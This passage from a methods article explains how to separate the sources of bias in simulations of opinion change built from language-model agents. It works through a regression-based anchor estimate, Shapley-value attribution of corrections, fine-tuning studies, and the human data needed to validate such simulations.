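The shifts and opinions are all recorded, so an ordinary regression can estimate α, β and γ, and the anchor is γ/β. This ratio is unreliable when β is small. If β is 0.34 and γ is 0.306, the anchor is 0.90, and an error of 0.01 in γ would raise it only to 0.93. If β is 0.02 and γ is 0.018, the anchor is again 0.90, but the same error would raise it to 1.40, which is impossible for a probability. Pokharel and Dantu warn that one discussion identifies only the product of β and the anchor, so they combined several runs.

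They compared this equation with two older ones: one in which agents only average opinions, and one in which each agent is also pulled back toward its own starting opinion. For all three models, the hidden-anchor equation best fitted the runs used to estimate it, but this was almost certain because it has more numbers to adjust. Predicting a run left out of the estimate was a fairer test. The scores below are the share of variation explained, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average shift.

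| Model | Hidden anchor, runs used in the fit | Hidden anchor, new run | Best older equation, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The method therefore clearly succeeded for only one model on one task. For the other two, the older equations predicted new runs at least as well.

The method could still help tell biases apart. If agents with very different personas all had the same anchor, the model prior would be the likely cause. Anchors close to each agent's starting opinion would suggest stubbornness or confirmation bias, and the designer would then need messages from allies to distinguish the two. Nobody has tried this, and the agents in the experiment had no personas.

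### When corrections interact

If a designer measures each bias by correcting it and recording how much the error falls, the result can depend on which bias the designer corrects first. In an invented example, 30% of a town's residents support a new tax after a month of debate, but a simulation puts support at 50%, an error of 20 percentage points. The designer can switch three corrections on or off: better information about poorly portrayed residents, local norms in place of foreign ones, and a realistic weighing of evidence. The errors are as follows.

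| Portrayal corrected | Norms corrected | Weighing of evidence corrected | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 16 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 |
| No | No | Yes | 18 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

A designer who first corrects how agents weigh evidence sees the error fall from 20 to 18 and attributes 2 points to confirmation bias. If the same correction is made last, the error falls from 10 to 0 and the designer attributes 10 points to that bias. Both results are correct, and they differ because making agents hold on to their opinions helps little if those opinions are wrong to begin with. This correction therefore works best after the other two.

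The corrections can be applied in six different orders. Across these orders, the correction for evidence reduces the error by 10, 8, 10, 4, 2 and 2 points, an average of 6. Averaging the other corrections in the same way gives each bias a share of the reduction that doesn't depend on the order.

| Correction | Reduction if made first | Reduction if made last | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
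| Portrayal | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Norms | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighing of evidence | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The averages add up to the full 20 points. Game theorists call such an average the Shapley value and use it to divide a reward among people who earned it together. It divides the error fairly among the biases but doesn't show how they interact, so a designer should also report the whole table of eight errors. Correcting portrayal and the weighing of evidence together removes 12 points, twice the 6 (4 + 2) removed by correcting them separately. Correcting portrayal and norms together removes 10 points, less than the 12 (4 + 8) removed by correcting them separately, perhaps because both corrections repair the same gap in the training text.

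Real errors can also cancel out. If one bias raises support for the tax and another lowers it, correcting only one can make the simulation less accurate. A designer who tries corrections one at a time and keeps only those that improve accuracy would then wrongly reject a valid correction.

### What a successful or failed correction reveals

The invented example assumes that each correction affects only one bias, but real corrections rarely do. If adding data about a group reduces errors for that group without affecting others, the model probably lacked information about it. If everyone's answers move in the same direction, the correction probably shifted a shared default.

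Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on how 22 groups of Americans had answered 3,229 survey questions. They trained each model on the percentage of each group that chose each answer, not just on the most popular answer. On a separate set of questions, the error of Llama-2-7B fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Giving every answer the same probability produces an error of 0.178, and two samples of real people from the same group differed by 0.031 through chance. Fine-tuning therefore closed almost half of the gap between the model's original error and the lowest achievable error.

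The gain was similar for all 22 groups, closing between 38% and 54% of the gap. Llama-2-7B also improved by about as much for age groups missing from the training data. If scarce information about particular groups had been the main problem, the gains should have been larger for those groups and carried over less easily to others. More likely, the model learned to use information that it largely already had. This evidence is only indirect, because Suh and colleagues did not measure how much text about each group the model had already been trained on.

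Czolgowski and Iyasele's fine-tuning experiment, published in September 2026, was less successful. They trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the most common survey answers of the five groups it portrayed worst, all of them American. The 1,180 training examples included no questions about religion. The researchers then tested the model on a question about how important God is in people's lives, rated from 1 to 10. Real Americans average 6.7, Slovaks 6.4 and Chinese people 2.8.

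| Personas | Change in Bielik's average error |
|---|---|
| The five American groups used in training | −16.8% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% |
| Chinese people | +50.2% |

The training seems to have raised everyone's answers, which made the simulation more accurate for Slovaks and less accurate for Chinese people. Afterwards, the five groups with the largest errors were all Chinese. An overall average would have hidden this, because the change across all 58 groups not used in training was small and not statistically significant.

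This pattern suggests a shared default more than separate gaps in the model's knowledge. But the training may have caused the shift, since the examples included no Chinese people whose answers should have stayed low. Suh and colleagues gave every group an equal number of examples, which may explain why their gains were more even, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Czolgowski and Iyasele also tested only one question in three countries.

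Training Qwen3-4B on five Chinese groups raised the average error for those groups by 13.9%. This is only weak evidence that the model had enough information about China. With only five groups, the change wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests, and a model this small may not learn much from about 1,000 examples. A correction can fail because it targets the wrong cause or because the correction itself is poor, so a failure is weaker evidence about the cause of a bias than a success.

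A correction is more informative when it targets one part of an explanation. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement that the issue is important. The opinion each copy drifted towards shifted in line with its training. The copy trained on strong disagreement drifted towards a negative opinion, which simple prompting had not achieved in any of the models. This is good evidence that the drift depends on what the model has learned, not only on the arguments it is given.

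### The human data each test needs

Most of the seven tests compare one version of a simulation with another. They can reveal a tendency in the model, but a designer needs human data to tell whether that tendency is a distortion.

| Test | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | The same people's opinions on two occasions, with a discussion in between for a randomly chosen half |
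| Negated statements | Answers to each wording from a randomly chosen half of a sample |
| Change of prompt language | Answers from bilingual people, randomly assigned to a language |
| Swapped or shuffled persona traits | Separate answers from each group, and from people with unusual combinations of traits |
| Base model or different developer's model | The full spread of human answers, not just the average |
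| Balanced evidence | Opinions before and after people on both sides read the same messages |

Small samples can make these comparisons useless. Czolgowski and Iyasele required at least ten real respondents for each persona. With samples near that minimum, the 95% confidence interval for a persona's error was about 0.30 wide, whereas the models' average errors for whole countries ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. With more than 300 respondents, the interval was narrower than 0.05.

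Many simulations have no comparison of this kind. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and 15 of those had no other check. Some researchers asked a language model to judge the output. Believable text is a poor guide to realistic behaviour. In one simulation of Reddit, agents copied other users' early likes and dislikes more than real people do, a difference that a reader of their posts could easily miss.

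Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum standards for validating a simulation. The check must concern the behaviour that the simulation is meant to explain, it must use human data or an experiment registered in advance, and the result must hold over repeated runs and reasonable changes in the settings. A study of how rumours spread should therefore compare how agents and people share rumours, not how they write. Matching a well-known social pattern is not enough, because the model may be reproducing it from its training data.

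By these standards, passing all seven tests without human data would show only that a simulation is consistent. I think this is fair, though somewhat strict for tests meant to find faults. A simulated voter who agrees with both a statement and its opposite is defective even if real voters do the same.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than collecting human data. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simple simulation with 100 agents that uses 10 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. At June 2025 prices for OpenAI's cheapest model, the input costs $1 and the output $4. Running all eight combinations of corrections 30 times each would cost 8 × 30 × $5 = $1,200. Using a leading model would cost far more, as would surveying people before and after a month of debate.

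### Cases that the tests cannot settle

Representation and cultural bias may be impossible to tell apart when a population, such as a small farming community, has little text and no survey data. Adding local text could correct both, and nobody can measure the direction of the errors without real answers from the community.

Some models fail to adopt the opinion a test requires. One agent that was supposed to oppose vaccination started out in favour of it, so its response to evidence doesn't show how a committed opponent would react. The designer then has agents on only one side of the issue, where confirmation bias and the model prior can produce the same shifts. Fine-tuning may create the missing opponents, but it may also change how they respond to evidence.

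Confirmation bias can be impossible to distinguish from reasonable distrust if every source a person trusts is on the same side. A designer who wants to reproduce opinions in an ordinary month may not need to tell them apart, as long as the agents' opinions change as much as real people's do. The difference matters when testing a new campaign, because a trusted messenger might persuade a distrustful person but not a biased one.

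Developers of commercial models often release neither the base model nor the training text, so outsiders can't compare training stages or count how often the text mentions a group. A designer can test such a model's behaviour but can only guess at the cause of any bias it shows.

There may also be no human data because the event hasn't happened yet, as with a proposed subsidy cut. The designer can then run a separate version of the simulation to correct for each plausible bias. If the simulated farmers reject the cut when they are better informed, when they follow local norms and when they are harder to persuade, the prediction doesn't depend on which bias caused the errors. If they reject it in only one version, the simulation can't predict what real farmers will do.
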